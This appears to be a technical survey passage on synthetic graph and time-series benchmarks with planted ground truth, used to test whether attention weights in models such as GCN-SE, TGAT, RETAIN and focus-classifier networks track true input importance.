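The formula comes from research on finding the classes when no labels are known. Abbe and Sandon (2015), in *Detection in the stochastic block model with multiple clusters*, write it with $a = np$ and $b = nq$. They proved a conjecture from statistical physics that a fast algorithm can group the nodes better than chance if the ratio is above 1, however many classes there are. *Exact Phase Transitions for Stochastic Block Models and Reconstruction on Trees* (2022) states the matching conjecture that no method can beat chance below 1 when there are at most four classes and more edges within classes than between them. Both statements are about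 very large graphs in which each node has only a few edges.

Suppose a graph has 200 nodes and 4 classes (both numbers are invented) and uses the basic edge probabilities from the GCN-SE tests, $p = 0.10$ and $q = 0.005$. The numerator is $200 \times 0.095^2 = 1.805$ and the denominator is $4 \times 0.115 = 0.46$, so the SNR is 3.9. Deleting half the edges at random halves both probabilities and lowers the SNR to 2.0. Raising the probabilities to 0.40 and 0.10, as in the GCN-SE test with four denser snapshots, increases it to 6.4. Both changes are in the direction Fan and colleagues expected.

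The threshold of 1 doesn't apply to GCN-SE, which is given the labels of many nodes. A more concrete measure here is the accuracy of a simple classifier that uses one snapshot. It assigns each unlabelled node to the class most common among its labelled neighbours, and guesses if there is a tie. With 70% of the nodes labelled, the training share in the GCN-SE experiments on real graphs, the classifier is right for 95% of the remaining nodes in the basic snapshot, 83% after the deletion, and 99.7% with the raised probabilities.

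When accuracy is near its ceiling, even a large drop in the SNR may hardly affect it. In a graph with 1,000 nodes and the same basic probabilities, deleting half the edges halves the SNR, from 19.6 to 9.8, but lowers the classifier's accuracy only from almost 100% to 99.8%. A model trained on that graph would gain little accuracy by lowering the weight of a thinned snapshot, so flat attention weights wouldn't be evidence that attention fails to track importance. Whoever plants the importance should check that the change affects the accuracy a model can achieve.

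### Density against purity

The SNR is a product of two quantities that a manipulation can change separately. *Stochastic block models with many communities and the Kesten--Stigum bound* (2025) writes it in an equivalent form (with $\lambda$ where $\rho$ stands here):

$$\mathrm{SNR} = d\rho^2, \qquad d = \frac{n(p+(k-1)q)}{k}, \qquad \rho = \frac{p-q}{p+(k-1)q}.$$

Here $d$ is the average number of edges per node. The other factor, $\rho$, is purity (the share of a node's neighbours that belong to its own class), rescaled so that 0 is the chance level and 1 means all neighbours share the node's class.

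Random deletion reduces $d$ and leaves purity at 87%, so the SNR falls in exact proportion to the edges removed, regardless of the number of nodes or classes. This makes one part of the GCN-SE deletion test easy to interpret, because removing 10%, 20% and 50% of the edges lowered the SNR by the same percentages.

Raising the probabilities to 0.40 and 0.10 changes edge count, information and purity together, which is why the larger attention weights in that test were hard to interpret. The number of edges per node rises from 5.75 to 35, while purity falls from 87% to 57%. Each edge is only about a quarter as informative, because $\rho^2$ drops from 0.68 to 0.18. Six times as many edges therefore add only 64% to the SNR.

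Even the 64% depends on the number of classes, though not on the number of nodes. If every class gets the raised probabilities, the gain is 11% with ten classes, and from thirteen classes upwards the SNR falls slightly. (A model that knows most of the labels benefits more from the extra edges than these figures suggest.)

Other choices of $p$ and $q$ would separate edge count from information. The table lists some for the 200-node graph, with the accuracy of the classifier that counts labelled neighbours.

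| Snapshot | $p$ | $q$ | Edges per node | Purity | SNR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.100 | 0.005 | 5.75 | 87% | 3.9 | 95% |
| Half the edges deleted | 0.050 | 0.0025 | 2.9 | 87% | 2.0 | 83% |
| Raised probabilities | 0.400 | 0.100 | 35 | 57% | 6.4 | 99.7% |
| Basic edge count, lower purity | 0.066 | 0.016 | 5.75 | 57% | 1.1 | 72% |
| Raised edge count, basic purity | 0.609 | 0.030 | 35 | 87% | 23.9 | about 100% |
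| Raised edge count, basic SNR | 0.351 | 0.116 | 35 | 50% | 3.9 | 98% |
| Edges based on random labels | 0.029 | 0.029 | 5.75 | 25% | 0 | 25% |

Lowering purity at a constant edge count tests whether the weights respond to information. If they follow the number of edges, they won't move. The reverse test adds edges and lowers purity until the SNR is back at 3.9. Weights that rise on those snapshots are following the edges. (The match is imperfect, since accuracy is 98% rather than 95%. With labelled nodes it may be better to match accuracy instead.)

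The scrambled snapshots in the GCN-SE tests are the extreme case of lowering purity while keeping the edge count constant, because $p$ equals $q$ when both are measured against the labels to be predicted.

A change can even keep every edge and alter only their order. *De Bruijn goes Neural* (Qarkaxhija, Perri and Scholtes, 2022) gives an example with two dynamic graphs, each with the same four nodes and the same 33 time-stamped links. In one graph, a link from A to B comes just before a link from B to C, so A can influence C through B. In the other, that order never occurs. Adding up the snapshots gives the same result for both graphs, so a label that depended on this path would plant importance only in time.

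### Old snapshots lose value without any manipulation

The basic GCN-SE generator has 5% drift per step, so 63% of nodes never change class between step 1 and step 10. With four classes, a few others leave their original class and return to it, so 65% of all nodes have the same label at both steps.

An old snapshot loses value faster than this because the labels at both ends of an edge can change. If we use an edge from step 1 to infer a node's label at step 10 from its neighbour's label at step 10, the result depends on how both labels changed in between. Let $\eta$ be the correlation between a node's labels at successive steps, which is $1 - 0.05 \times 4/3 = 0.933$ here. For a snapshot that is $s$ steps old, $\rho$ is multiplied by $\eta^{2s}$ and the SNR by $\eta^{4s}$.

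In the 200-node graph, the SNR with respect to the final labels is 3.9 at step 10, 2.3 at step 8, 1.0 at step 5 and 0.3 at step 1. Purity falls from 87% to 43% over the same range. The steps therefore differ in planted importance before anyone deletes or adds an edge.

If thinning removes half the edges at step 8, its SNR is 1.1, still about twice the 0.57 of an intact step 3. An answer key that marked the thinned snapshots as unimportant and all others as important would therefore count a correct ranking as an error. The right comparison is between the weight of a thinned step and its weight in the unaltered graph, which is how Fan and colleagues presented their results.

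A model that combines snapshots can do better than these separate values suggest. Ghasemian, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Detectability thresholds and optimal algorithms for community structure in dynamic networks*, studied a dynamic block model in which each node keeps its label with probability $\eta$ at each step and otherwise draws a new one at random from all the classes. They treat a node's earlier and later versions as two extra neighbours and derive the condition for detecting the classes in a long sequence:

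$$d\rho^2 > \frac{1-\eta^2}{1+\eta^2}.$$

If labels are redrawn at every step, $\eta$ is 0 and the threshold is 1, as for a single graph. If labels never change, the threshold is 0, so any difference between $p$ and $q$ suffices given enough snapshots. With 5% drift and four classes, the threshold is about 0.07. Snapshots can therefore be valuable together even if each would be useless alone, and planting a separate score for each snapshot does not capture this.

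Ghasemian and colleagues also provide a way to calculate the joint value. Their algorithm, belief propagation, repeatedly updates each node's class probabilities using its neighbours in the same snapshot and its own past and future. No method is more accurate on large sparse graphs of this type. The drop in accuracy after removing one snapshot and rerunning the algorithm would therefore show how much that snapshot adds to the rest for an ideal observer. This drop would be a planted importance because it would depend only on the generator, not on any trained network.

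### The best rate of forgetting

Yao and Joe-Wong used the block model to derive the time weights by finding the best $\lambda$, the weight of the newest snapshot in their running average of the edge tables. If $\lambda$ is too small, the average includes many edges from before nodes changed class. If it is too large, the average depends on few snapshots and therefore few edges.

They bound the error of the averaged table by a sum with one term for each problem:

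$$\text{error} \lesssim \sqrt{n\alpha\lambda} + n\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{\lambda}}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the probability of an edge within a class and $\varepsilon$ is the chance per step that a node changes class. The first term is the random noise in the edges, which grows with $\lambda$. The second is the error from outdated edges, which shrinks as $\lambda$ grows. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, at

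$$\lambda^* = \sqrt{n\alpha\varepsilon},$$

or at 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

In their own simulated graph, $n$ is 200, $\alpha$ is 0.02, and nodes leave the more stable class with probability 5% and the less stable class with probability 10%. The formula gives 0.45 for the more stable class and 0.63 for the less stable one. The last three snapshots should then have weights of 0.45, 0.25 and 0.14 for edges within the more stable class, and 0.63, 0.23 and 0.09 for edges within the less stable one. GCN-SE learns a single list of weights for all nodes, which can't be ideal for both classes.

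The sign $\lesssim$ means that the bound leaves out constant factors, which move the minimum, so the formula is only a partial answer key for attention over time. In the 200-node graph with $\alpha = 0.10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, it gives $\lambda = 1$, which means ignoring every snapshot except the last. Using the class size of 50 instead of $n$ would change only a constant in the bound, but would give $\lambda = 0.5$. The theory therefore reliably predicts how the best $\lambda$ changes, but not its value. For example, if the chance of changing class rises from 1% to 4%, the best $\lambda$ should double.

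The formula also predicts that denser graphs call for faster forgetting, because one dense snapshot is enough to identify the current classes. Adding edges to every snapshot would therefore make the older snapshots less important, even though each would contain more information.

Yao and Joe-Wong checked the direction of these effects by trying many decay rates on simulated graphs. The best rate rose with the number of nodes and with the edge probability, and it was higher for the class that nodes left more often. They also report that the rates their neural network learned match the theory, but they do not give those rates. Fan and colleagues did not compare GCN-SE's weights with this formula. A test could vary $\varepsilon$ and plot the learned weights against the predicted change in $\lambda^*$ without knowing the constants.

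### Newer generators and their answer keys

Since 2024, researchers have built several other kinds of synthetic temporal graph. Some of these plant importance more sharply than a block model can, but few people have used them to examine attention.

Zhao and Zhang (2024), in *Causality-Inspired Spatial-Temporal Explanations for Dynamic Graph Neural Networks*, converted static benchmarks into sequences of five snapshots. In one benchmark, 80 five-node, house-shaped patterns are attached to a random network of 300 nodes. The edges of each house appear gradually, and a node's label depends on its position in the house and on which part appeared first, so the generator plants both position and order as ground truth.

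Zhao and Zhang trained a separate explainer that gives each snapshot a softmax weight. In the one example they show, the weights are 0.031, 0.172, 0.225, 0.237 and 0.335. They rise as the house becomes more complete, but only slightly at the fourth step, when it gains no edges. This is encouraging, but the weights belong to the explainer, not the network it explains, and a more complete house also has more edges. The reported "explanation accuracy" of 97.8% measures how often the network gives the same answer for the selected edges as for the whole graph, not how much those edges overlap with the house.

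The network's accuracy on this dataset is also low, at 40.2%. Since 300 of the 700 nodes belong to the base graph and share one label, always choosing that label would be right about 43% of the time. There is no particular reason to expect an explanation of such a network to point to the planted pattern.

Hayes, Schumacher and Strohmaier (2025), in *What Do Temporal Graph Learning Models Learn?*, tested eight models, including the attention-based TGAT and DyGFormer, for properties such as density, recency and homophily (the tendency of similar nodes to connect). They examined predicted edge probabilities, not attention weights. For density, they used real networks, and none of the models predicted a realistic number of edges. For homophily, they generated a block model with 1,000 nodes in two groups, $p = 0.005$ and $q = 0.001$, and gave the models the group labels. Each snapshot has an SNR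 of 1.3, so the groups matter, but all 100 snapshots matter equally, which leaves no differences in importance for time weights to track.

Their recency test has a similar limitation. They sampled a new random set of edges at each of ten steps, never repeating an edge, and tested whether the models gave higher probabilities to recently seen edges. The models didn't, and Hayes and colleagues count this as a failure to learn recency. But an edge from step 9 was no more likely to return than one from step 1, so recency had no planted importance and equal probabilities were a reasonable response. The result shows that the models have no built-in preference for recent edges, but not whether they would learn one from data in which recent edges are more likely to return.

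*T-GRAB* (Dizaji, Tjandra and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest ground truth for which time steps matter. It is a set of synthetic tasks in which models predict the edges of the next snapshot. In its cause-and-effect task, 100 nodes form random edges with probability 1% at every step, and an additional "memory node" connects to exactly those nodes that had an edge $\ell$ steps earlier. To predict the memory node's edges, a model needs the snapshot from $\ell$ steps ago. The random edges at all other steps are irrelevant, and every step has about the same number of them, so a model can't use density to find the relevant step.

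The other tasks vary this idea. In the long-range task, paths of a chosen length start from a source node, and a target node later connects to their endpoints, so the important edges have a position in the graph as well as in time. The periodicity task repeats a cycle of graphs. Its ground truth for importance is weaker, because all earlier copies of the right graph are equally useful. But the task does reveal when models take a shortcut. If each graph stays in place for many steps, models can score well by copying the last snapshot, but they then do badly at the steps where the graph changes.

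Dizaji and colleagues tested eleven methods, including TGAT and DyGFormer, but reported only how well they predicted edges. No published study appears to have compared these models' attention weights with the planted lag. That comparison would be simple for short lags, but at lags of 64 and 256 all the methods fell to about the level of a baseline that predicts every edge it has seen before, so their weights would mean little there.

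Low weights at long lags could also simply result from how the models sample neighbours. TGAT and similar models sample a limited number of past neighbours for each node, 20 in the main T-GRAB experiments. An ordinary node in the cause-and-effect task takes part in about 1.6 edges per step, including those to the memory node. If the model samples the latest 20, they go back only about 12 steps. A one-layer model can't give weight to a step it never receives. Consistent with this explanation, accuracy at lag 64 improved in several models with larger samples.

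*TempME* (2023) averages the attention weights of two related temporal models, TGAT and TGN, over all heads and layers to get an importance score for each event. But it evaluates the scores on six real datasets, which have no planted ground truth.

*Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) tested TGAT on synthetic data in which all gaps between events were equal and all node features were zero. The task was to predict the absolute time of an event. TGAT receives only the gaps, so it should have been unable to do this, but it predicted the time accurately. A post-hoc attribution method based on Shapley values (which average an input's effect over many combinations of the other inputs) repeatedly singled out one event that should have carried no information.

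The cause was in the attention code. TGAT fills missing neighbours' places with dummy entries, which normally get very low scores. If a node has no real neighbours, all the scores are equally low, and softmax turns them into equal weights that sum to one. With 20 empty places, each would have a weight of 0.05. These weights on neighbours that didn't exist leaked a signal that the model learned to use.

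Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Feature-induced Information Flow* that TGN-style networks update a stored vector for each node, its memory, after every event, before the final stage combines a node with its neighbours. An early infection can affect a prediction through a chain of these updates. Explanations that cover only the final stage miss that route, as would attention weights computed there. Xiong and colleagues built simulated epidemics and social networks with known explanations, and traced relevance backwards through the whole network, including the memory updates. On their data, this recovered the planted chains of events better than existing methods that start from the final stage.

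## Planting the decisive moment and variable in a time series

GCN-SE has one weight per snapshot, so its weights can indicate only which time steps matter. A doctor reading a patient's chart also wants to know which measurement mattered at that step. In *What went wrong and when?*, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2020) simulated three datasets with ground truth for both. Each series is a grid of variables by time steps, and the ground truth marks individual cells. They built the data mainly to evaluate FIT, their own post-hoc attribution method, but they also tested an attention model called RETAIN, which scored far below chance on one dataset and about at chance on the other two.

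### Three generators

In all three datasets the label can change during a series, so there is a label to predict at every step. The simplest dataset is Spike:

1. Generate three variables, each with 80 steps of random background.
2. Add spikes at random times, including to variables that have nothing to do with the label.
3. Set the label to 0 at the start, and switch it to 1 for good when one chosen variable spikes.
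4. Mark one cell as important, namely the chosen variable at the moment of that spike.

Each series therefore has 240 cells, at most one of which is important. If the chosen variable never spikes, no cell is important. Without the irrelevant spikes, a method could find the important cell just by flagging unusual values.

State is less direct. A hidden state switches at random times, and it decides both how the three variables behave and which of them sets the label. Write $s_t$ for the state at step $t$ and $d(s_t)$ for the variable that counts in that state. The generator then draws the label at random with probability

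$$P(y_t = 1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x_{t,\,d(s_t)}}},$$

where $x_{t,d}$ is the value of variable $d$ at step $t$. If the relevant variable is at 1, the label is 1 with probability 0.73. The other variables have no direct effect until the state changes.

Switch-Feature works the same way but has three hidden states and draws the variables from Gaussian processes, which are random curves whose neighbouring values are similar.

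The answer key for State and Switch-Feature marks only the cells at a change of state as important, even though the label depends on the relevant variable at every step. If variable 3 takes over from variable 2 at step 40, the key marks variable 3 at step 40 but not at step 41, although the label there depends just as much on its value.

### How RETAIN scores a cell

Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, designed the model for health records, and trained it to predict heart failure on a set of cases and controls drawn from the records of 263,683 patients. A time step in their data is a visit, and the variables are diagnoses, medications and procedures. RETAIN makes a prediction at step $i$ in four stages:

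1. It turns the input at each step $j$ into a vector, $v_j = W_{emb}\,x_j$, using the same matrix throughout.
2. A recurrent network reads these vectors backwards, from the latest to the earliest. A softmax over its scores gives one time weight $\alpha_j$ per step.
3. A second recurrent network also reads backwards and produces a list of numbers $\beta_j$ for each step. These lie between −1 and 1, and there is one for each coordinate of $v_j$.
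4. The model computes $c = \sum_j \alpha_j\,(\beta_j \odot v_j)$, where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and a final layer with matrix $W$ turns $c$ into a prediction.

Choi and colleagues call the $\beta$ numbers variable-level attention, but they belong to coordinates of the vector, and each coordinate can mix several variables. To get back to the variables, they expand the sum and collect everything that multiplies variable $k$ at step $j$:

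$$\omega_{j,k} = \alpha_j\, W\!\left(\beta_j \odot W_{emb}[:,k]\right) x_{j,k}.$$

Here $W_{emb}[:,k]$ is the column of $W_{emb}$ for variable $k$. For each possible label, the two sets of weights, the learned matrices, and the input value combine into one number per cell. These numbers and a constant add up exactly to the model's score for that label before the final softmax.

This is a better candidate for an importance score than the raw time weight, which is only one factor in the product.

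RETAIN also avoids a problem with Jain and Wallace's BiLSTM, whose hidden vectors had already mixed information from different words before attention weighted them. In RETAIN, the vector $v_j$ holds information only from step $j$. Of the attention models, RETAIN is the most likely to do well on a grid with planted cells.

### Below chance on the easiest dataset

It didn't. These are the AUROC scores that Tonekaboni and colleagues report against the planted cells:

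| Dataset | RETAIN | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| Spike | 0.249 | 0.968 |
| State | 0.510 | 0.798 |
| Switch-Feature | 0.521 | 0.720 |

An AUROC of 0.249 means that an unimportant cell scores higher than the decisive spike about three times in four. On a grid of 240 cells, about 180 rank above the spike.

Weights unrelated to the spike would score about 0.5, and reversing RETAIN's ranking would raise its AUROC to 0.751. The scores therefore carry information about where the spike is, but in the wrong direction. The sign of $\omega$ could be responsible. A spike that makes label 1 more likely adds to the score for label 1 and may subtract from the score for label 0, so ranking the cells by their contribution to label 0 would put the spike near the bottom.

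AUROC alone can overstate how well a method performs on this dataset. LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered inputs, has an AUROC of 0.926 on Spike, not far behind the best, but an AUPRC of only 0.010. An AUROC of 0.926 means that, on average, 7.4% of the 239 unimportant cells, or about 18, rank ahead of the important one. If the spike always ranked 19th, precision at that point would be 1/19, or 0.053.

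The reported figure is lower still, probably because the evaluation pooled the cells of all series into one ranking. If both metrics were averaged series by series, an AUROC of 0.926 would imply an average precision of at least about 0.053. In a pooled ranking, the series without any important cell contribute only false alarms. With 1,000 series and one important cell each in half of them, there are 500 important cells among 240,000, and about 17,700 unimportant cells outscore a typical important one. At the point in the ranking where half the important cells have been found, precision is about 250 in 18,000, or 0.014, which is close to the figure reported for LIME.

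A random ranking would have an AUPRC of at most 1/240, or 0.004. LIME therefore did better than chance on both measures, but it would still be useless to a doctor who looked at the ten highest-ranked cells.

### Whose importance the weights describe

RETAIN's low score in the table could come from its attention weights or from the model itself, because the comparison changes both the explanation method and the model. The other methods all explain the same trained network, a recurrent model that had an AUC of 0.99 on Spike, while RETAIN's weights explain RETAIN, a different model that was trained separately. The table alone therefore doesn't show that attention weights are bad explanations.

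*What went wrong and when?* (Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2020) doesn't report how well RETAIN predicted the labels, which is the obvious thing to check. In the results table, the name RETAIN has a superscript 2 with no matching footnote. Two of the NeurIPS reviews pointed this out before publication, but the final version still has the mark and no footnote, and the appendix doesn't give the accuracy either.

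If RETAIN performed at chance on Spike, its weights are not evidence about attention in models that work. There is some reason to doubt that it did, because the task is easy and RETAIN's structure allows a simple solution, with a large time weight on the spike and $\beta$ values that let only the chosen variable through. Choi and colleagues also found it about as accurate as an ordinary recurrent network at predicting heart failure on real data. The missing performance figure for Spike is still needed, since a model can fail on an easy task because of a poor learning rate or too little training.

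Suppose RETAIN was accurate after all. It could still have used the spike without giving it a large contribution, because of the way it computes the weights. Take a prediction at step 80 and a spike at step 50. The two recurrent networks read backwards from step 80, so by the time they reach step 49 they have read the spike, and they can change the weights of steps 1 to 49 in response. Those weights then move the output. The formula for $\omega$ treats the weights as fixed numbers, so it credits the whole effect to the cells at steps 1 to 49 and none of it to the spike. (The gradient scores in Jain and Wallace's study have the same gap, because they too hold the weights fixed.)

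Choi and colleagues intended something close to this. They say they wanted "to delegate a considerable portion of the prediction responsibility" to the process that generates the weights. Nobody has shown that the RETAIN trained on Spike worked this way, but if it did, the contributions would still add up exactly to the output while pointing to the wrong cells.

An ordinary removal test on RETAIN itself would distinguish between these explanations. If deleting the spike changes RETAIN's prediction and $\omega$ ranks the spike low, the weights are at fault. If deleting the spike changes nothing, the model never used it, and a faithful explanation should rank it low. Without that test, the 0.249 is good evidence that someone can train RETAIN, read its contributions in the recommended way and get the wrong cell, but much weaker evidence about why.

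### Is the moment of change a fair answer key?

Tonekaboni and colleagues' key matches their own method's idea of importance. FIT scores a set of variables $S$ at step $t$ by how much of the change in the prediction at that step it accounts for:

$$I(S,t) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_t \,\Vert\, p_{t-1}\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(p_t \,\Vert\, p_{S,t}\big).$$

Here $p_t$ is the network's prediction given all the data up to step $t$, $p_{t-1}$ is its prediction one step earlier, and $p_{S,t}$ is its prediction when only the variables in $S$ are known at step $t$ and a generator network fills in the rest. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

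Suppose the probability of label 1 jumps from 0.05 to 0.95 when the chosen variable spikes, which makes the first term 2.65. If the spike alone produces the same 0.95, the second term is 0 and the spike scores 2.65. A variable that on its own leaves the prediction at 0.05 scores 0. One step later the prediction is still 0.95, so every cell at that step scores 0.

A method that looks for change has an advantage on data whose ground truth marks changes. One NeurIPS reviewer objected to limiting importance to change. In the reviewer's example, the label flips only when a variable is at 1 for two steps in a row. Both values are necessary, but FIT gives all the credit to the second. The reviewer added that RETAIN does not seem to share this shortcoming, and mentioned drugs, which may have little effect at first and a large one later. Another reviewer asked which cell should count as important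 if the label flips at the second spike. The NeurIPS meta-review (2020) asked for a revision that addressed the point.

On Spike, though, the key is fair to RETAIN. Once the chosen variable has spiked, the label stays at 1, so the spike is the evidence for the prediction at every later step too. A model that looks back from step 80 should find the same cell that FIT finds at the moment of the jump. (If the same variable spikes again later, either spike would justify the prediction, and the key marks only the one that flipped the label. That could cost RETAIN some points, but it wouldn't push the score below chance.)

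In the other two datasets, the key marks a change in the rule, which need not change the outcome. Within one state of the State data, for example, the relevant variable can go from −1 to 1, raising the probability of label 1 from 0.27 to 0.73, and the key marks nothing. When the state changes, the old and new relevant variables may both be at 0.5, so the probability stays at 0.62, but the key still marks a cell.

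To see how much this could hurt an explanation that was right by a broader standard, suppose a method always identifies which of the three variables sets the label, and gives that variable a score of 1 at every step and the others 0. All the important cells score 1. Of the unimportant cells, about two thirds score 0 and one third tie at 1. AUROC counts a tie as half, so the result is 2/3 + 1/6, or 0.83, if changes of state are rare. That is higher than the best method's result on both datasets.

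RETAIN's scores of 0.510 and 0.521 are far below 0.83, so the narrow key can't fully explain them. If RETAIN had followed the relevant variable from step to step, its scores would have reflected that even under this key.

RETAIN, however, computes new weights for every prediction, so a series of 80 steps has 80 sets of them, or 3,240 time weights in all. The comparison needs one score per cell, so whoever runs the test has to choose which predictions the scores come from. If they come from the last prediction alone, then on State only the last value of one variable affects the label directly, and earlier cells only help to work out the current state. A change of state near the beginning has almost no effect on that prediction. Even perfectly faithful weights would then score near 0.5, as RETAIN's do.

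Spike is therefore the only one of the three datasets where RETAIN's score is clear evidence against its explanations, and the missing accuracy matters most there.

### Attention and planted series since 2020

Leung, Rooke and colleagues later reused the Spike and State data for a newer attribution method. They added four versions of Spike in which the label reacts one to four steps late, so the evidence and the change in the label fall on different steps. This answers part of the reviewers' objection. The commands on their code page run seven earlier explainers, including FIT, but no attention model, so this follow-up neither confirms nor overturns RETAIN's result.

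Medical researchers still read RETAIN-style weights as importance. In *No Black Box Anymore*, Li, Yao and Padman (2025) built TFCAM, which combines RETAIN's two kinds of weights with transformer attention. They trained TFCAM and RETAIN to predict which of 1,422 patients with chronic kidney disease would progress to end-stage disease, and 86 did. RETAIN had an AUROC of 0.93 and TFCAM 0.95.

Both models put their largest time weights on the last six months of a two-year window. This is medically plausible, but the pattern may come partly from the design, because Choi and colleagues had RETAIN read backwards partly so that recent visits would be likely to get more attention. TFCAM ranks eGFR, the standard measure of kidney function, 6th among the variables, while RETAIN ranks it 14th. Li and colleagues prefer TFCAM's ranking because it fits clinical knowledge better. But a model may predict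 well from other variables that carry the same information, in which case a low rank for eGFR would describe that model correctly, and real patient data provide no ground truth for checking this.

The 2020 test wouldn't be hard to rerun. Tonekaboni and colleagues' code page, *time series explainability*, has scripts that generate the data with ground-truth importance labels, and it includes RETAIN as one of the explainers. Someone could retrain RETAIN on Spike, record its accuracy this time, and delete the spike to see whether the prediction changes. Baer wrote in March 2026 that each study still builds its planted series from scratch, and released software so that they don't have to.

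## Accurate models that attend to the wrong segment

RETAIN's low score on Spike was hard to interpret because nobody reported whether the model had learned the task. *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2022) reports both task accuracy and how often the largest attention weight is on the right input. Its small attention models reached 100% accuracy on planted data but still put the largest weight on the wrong input in about three cases out of ten.

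They began with real data, using the caption model from *Show, Attend and Tell* (2015), which spreads its attention weights over 196 patches of a photograph. When the model produced a word such as "dog", they compared the weights with the dataset's box around the dog. The mean cosine similarity (1 means the two patterns are proportional) was 0.54, against 0.24 for 20 random patches. These two scores aren't directly comparable, because equal weights on every patch would score 0.5 for any box that covers a quarter of the picture. The fairer comparison keeps only the 20 largest weights and sets them all to 1, which scores 0.43 against the 0.24. Even then, a box contains many patches that don't matter, and the model may be using patches outside it.

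### One segment in nine

Their planted task is called selective dependence classification. Each case is a mosaic of segments, nine in most of the experiments, and a single foreground segment determines the label. The generator works like this:

1. Pick a position $i^*$ for the foreground segment and a label $y$, both at random.
2. Draw the foreground segment from the distribution $D_y$ that belongs to that label.
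3. Draw the other eight segments independently from a background distribution $D_0$.
4. Give the model the mosaic and the label, but not the position.

The background segments have no connection to the label, so their planted importance is zero.

The model has two parts. A focus network $f$ scores each segment separately, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights. A classifier $g$ then receives only the weighted average of the segments:

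$$a = \mathrm{softmax}\big(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_m)\big), \qquad \tilde{x} = \sum_j a_j x_j, \qquad \hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(g(\tilde{x})\big).$$

Nothing mixes the segments before the weighting, so the main excuse for Jain and Wallace's BiLSTM isn't available here.

The score for the weights is FT (short for "focus true"), the share of cases in which the foreground segment gets the highest weight:

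$$\mathrm{FT} = P\big(f(x_{i^*}) > \max_{j \neq i^*} f(x_j)\big).$$

Picking a segment at random gives an FT of 11%. FT is stricter than AUROC, since a foreground segment that always ranks second has an AUROC of 0.88 and an FT of zero. But FT ignores the size of the weights, so a foreground weight of 0.12 against eight background weights of 0.11 counts as a full success.

Pandey and colleagues found three ways an accurate model can get a poor FT. They demonstrated each with 200 training mosaics, using points in a plane as segments.

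### One class treated as background

One example has three classes, and both the focus network and the classifier are linear. The trained focus network scored classes 1 and 3 above the background, but it scored class 2 mostly below it.

Suppose, for illustration, that the background scores 0, classes 1 and 3 score 5, and class 2 scores −5. The foreground weight is then 0.95 for classes 1 and 3 and 0.0008 for class 2, so the average for a class 2 mosaic is almost entirely background. The classifier can still recognise class 2 by elimination, because no other class produces an average like that. The trained model had 100% accuracy and an FT of about 67%, or two classes out of three.

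A pair of linear functions with 100% accuracy and 100% FT exists for this data. Training didn't find it, since the loss depends only on the predicted label and so doesn't directly reward high FT.

If you replace the foreground segment of a class 2 mosaic with another background segment, the average barely changes and the model still predicts class 2. The used importance of the foreground segment is therefore close to zero, as its tiny weight suggests. The weights disagree with planted importance because the model doesn't use the planted evidence. It would still be misleading to read the largest weight as the reason for the prediction. Pandey and colleagues note that such a reading might explain the label "dog" by a patch of blue sky.

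### No correct focus function to learn

In another example the background points lie where no straight line can separate them from the foreground, so no linear focus function is correct.

A simple arrangement of this kind, which may differ from the paper's, puts the three classes at the corners of a triangle and the background in the middle. A linear score rises steadily in one direction across the plane, so at least one corner always scores below the middle, and FT can't exceed 67%. The focus network therefore overlooks a class, and the classifier compensates by assigning background-like averages to that class, which means it gives a class label to pure background. Although each part is wrong by itself, together they had 100% accuracy, again with an FT of about 67%.

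The symptoms are the same as before, but the fix depends on the cause. Retraining might fix a linear model that missed a good solution, but here it can only change which class the focus network fails to attend to. A focus network that can compute distance from the middle would remove the obstacle, although training could still end up with elimination.

### A classifier that learns from the plain average

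At the start of training, the focus scores are nearly equal, so each of the nine segments has a weight of about 1/9. If the classifier is powerful enough to separate the classes from this plain average of the segments, the loss falls to almost nothing before the focus network has learned much.

Pandey and colleagues showed this with six classes, a linear focus network and a classifier with a nonlinear layer. The negative of the first coordinate would have been a very simple and correct focus function, but the trained network tended to give more weight to background segments for three of the six classes. Accuracy was 100% and FT was about 70%.

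A small example shows why the focus network stops improving. Let each segment consist of two numbers:

- The first number is 1 in the foreground segment and 0 in the background.
- The second is +1 in a foreground segment of class A, −1 in one of class B, and 0 in the background.

A perfect focus function exists because the first number marks the foreground. But with equal weights, the second number of the average is +0.11 for class A and −0.11 for class B, so the classifier can be right every time using only the sign, without help from the focus network.

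Now suppose the classifier multiplies that number by a strength $w$, which training increases, and converts the result to a probability. If the foreground segment has weight $a$, the right class gets the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-aw})$. The rate at which the loss falls as the foreground score rises is

$$w\,a(1-a)(1-p).$$

This is the pressure on the focus network to improve. With equal weights it takes these values:

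| Classifier strength $w$ | Probability of the right class | Pressure on the focus network |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| 50 | 0.996 | 0.019 |
| 100 | 0.99999 | 0.00015 |

Accuracy is 100% in every row, but the pressure falls by a factor of more than 1,600.

The classifier's own learning slows down by the same factor, $1-p$, so the two parts stall together. What matters is how far the focus network has got by then. Let $u$ be the foreground score minus the background score, and let the focus network learn $r$ times as fast as the classifier. If $u$ and $w$ both start at zero, dividing one learning rate by the other and integrating gives

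$$\frac{e^u - 1}{8} + u = \frac{r\,w^2}{2}.$$

The foreground weight can differ widely between models that predict equally well. When the classifier reaches a probability of 0.99, the weight is 0.90 if both parts learn at the same speed ($r = 1$), 0.28 if the classifier learns 100 times faster, and 0.15 if it learns 1,000 times faster.

FT is still 100% in all of them, because the foreground weight stays slightly above the background weights. But if random starting values put the foreground's score 1 point below the background's, the model with the fastest classifier ends with a foreground weight of 0.103 and background weights of 0.112. Accuracy is then 100% and FT is zero.

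Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2023), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Attention Networks*, derived the general equations behind this calculation for any number of classes. They checked the pattern on photographs by fixing the foreground weight and training only the classifier. With moderately large fixed weights, the loss still fell to about zero, so increasing the weight further brought almost no benefit.

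### Nine photographs in a mosaic

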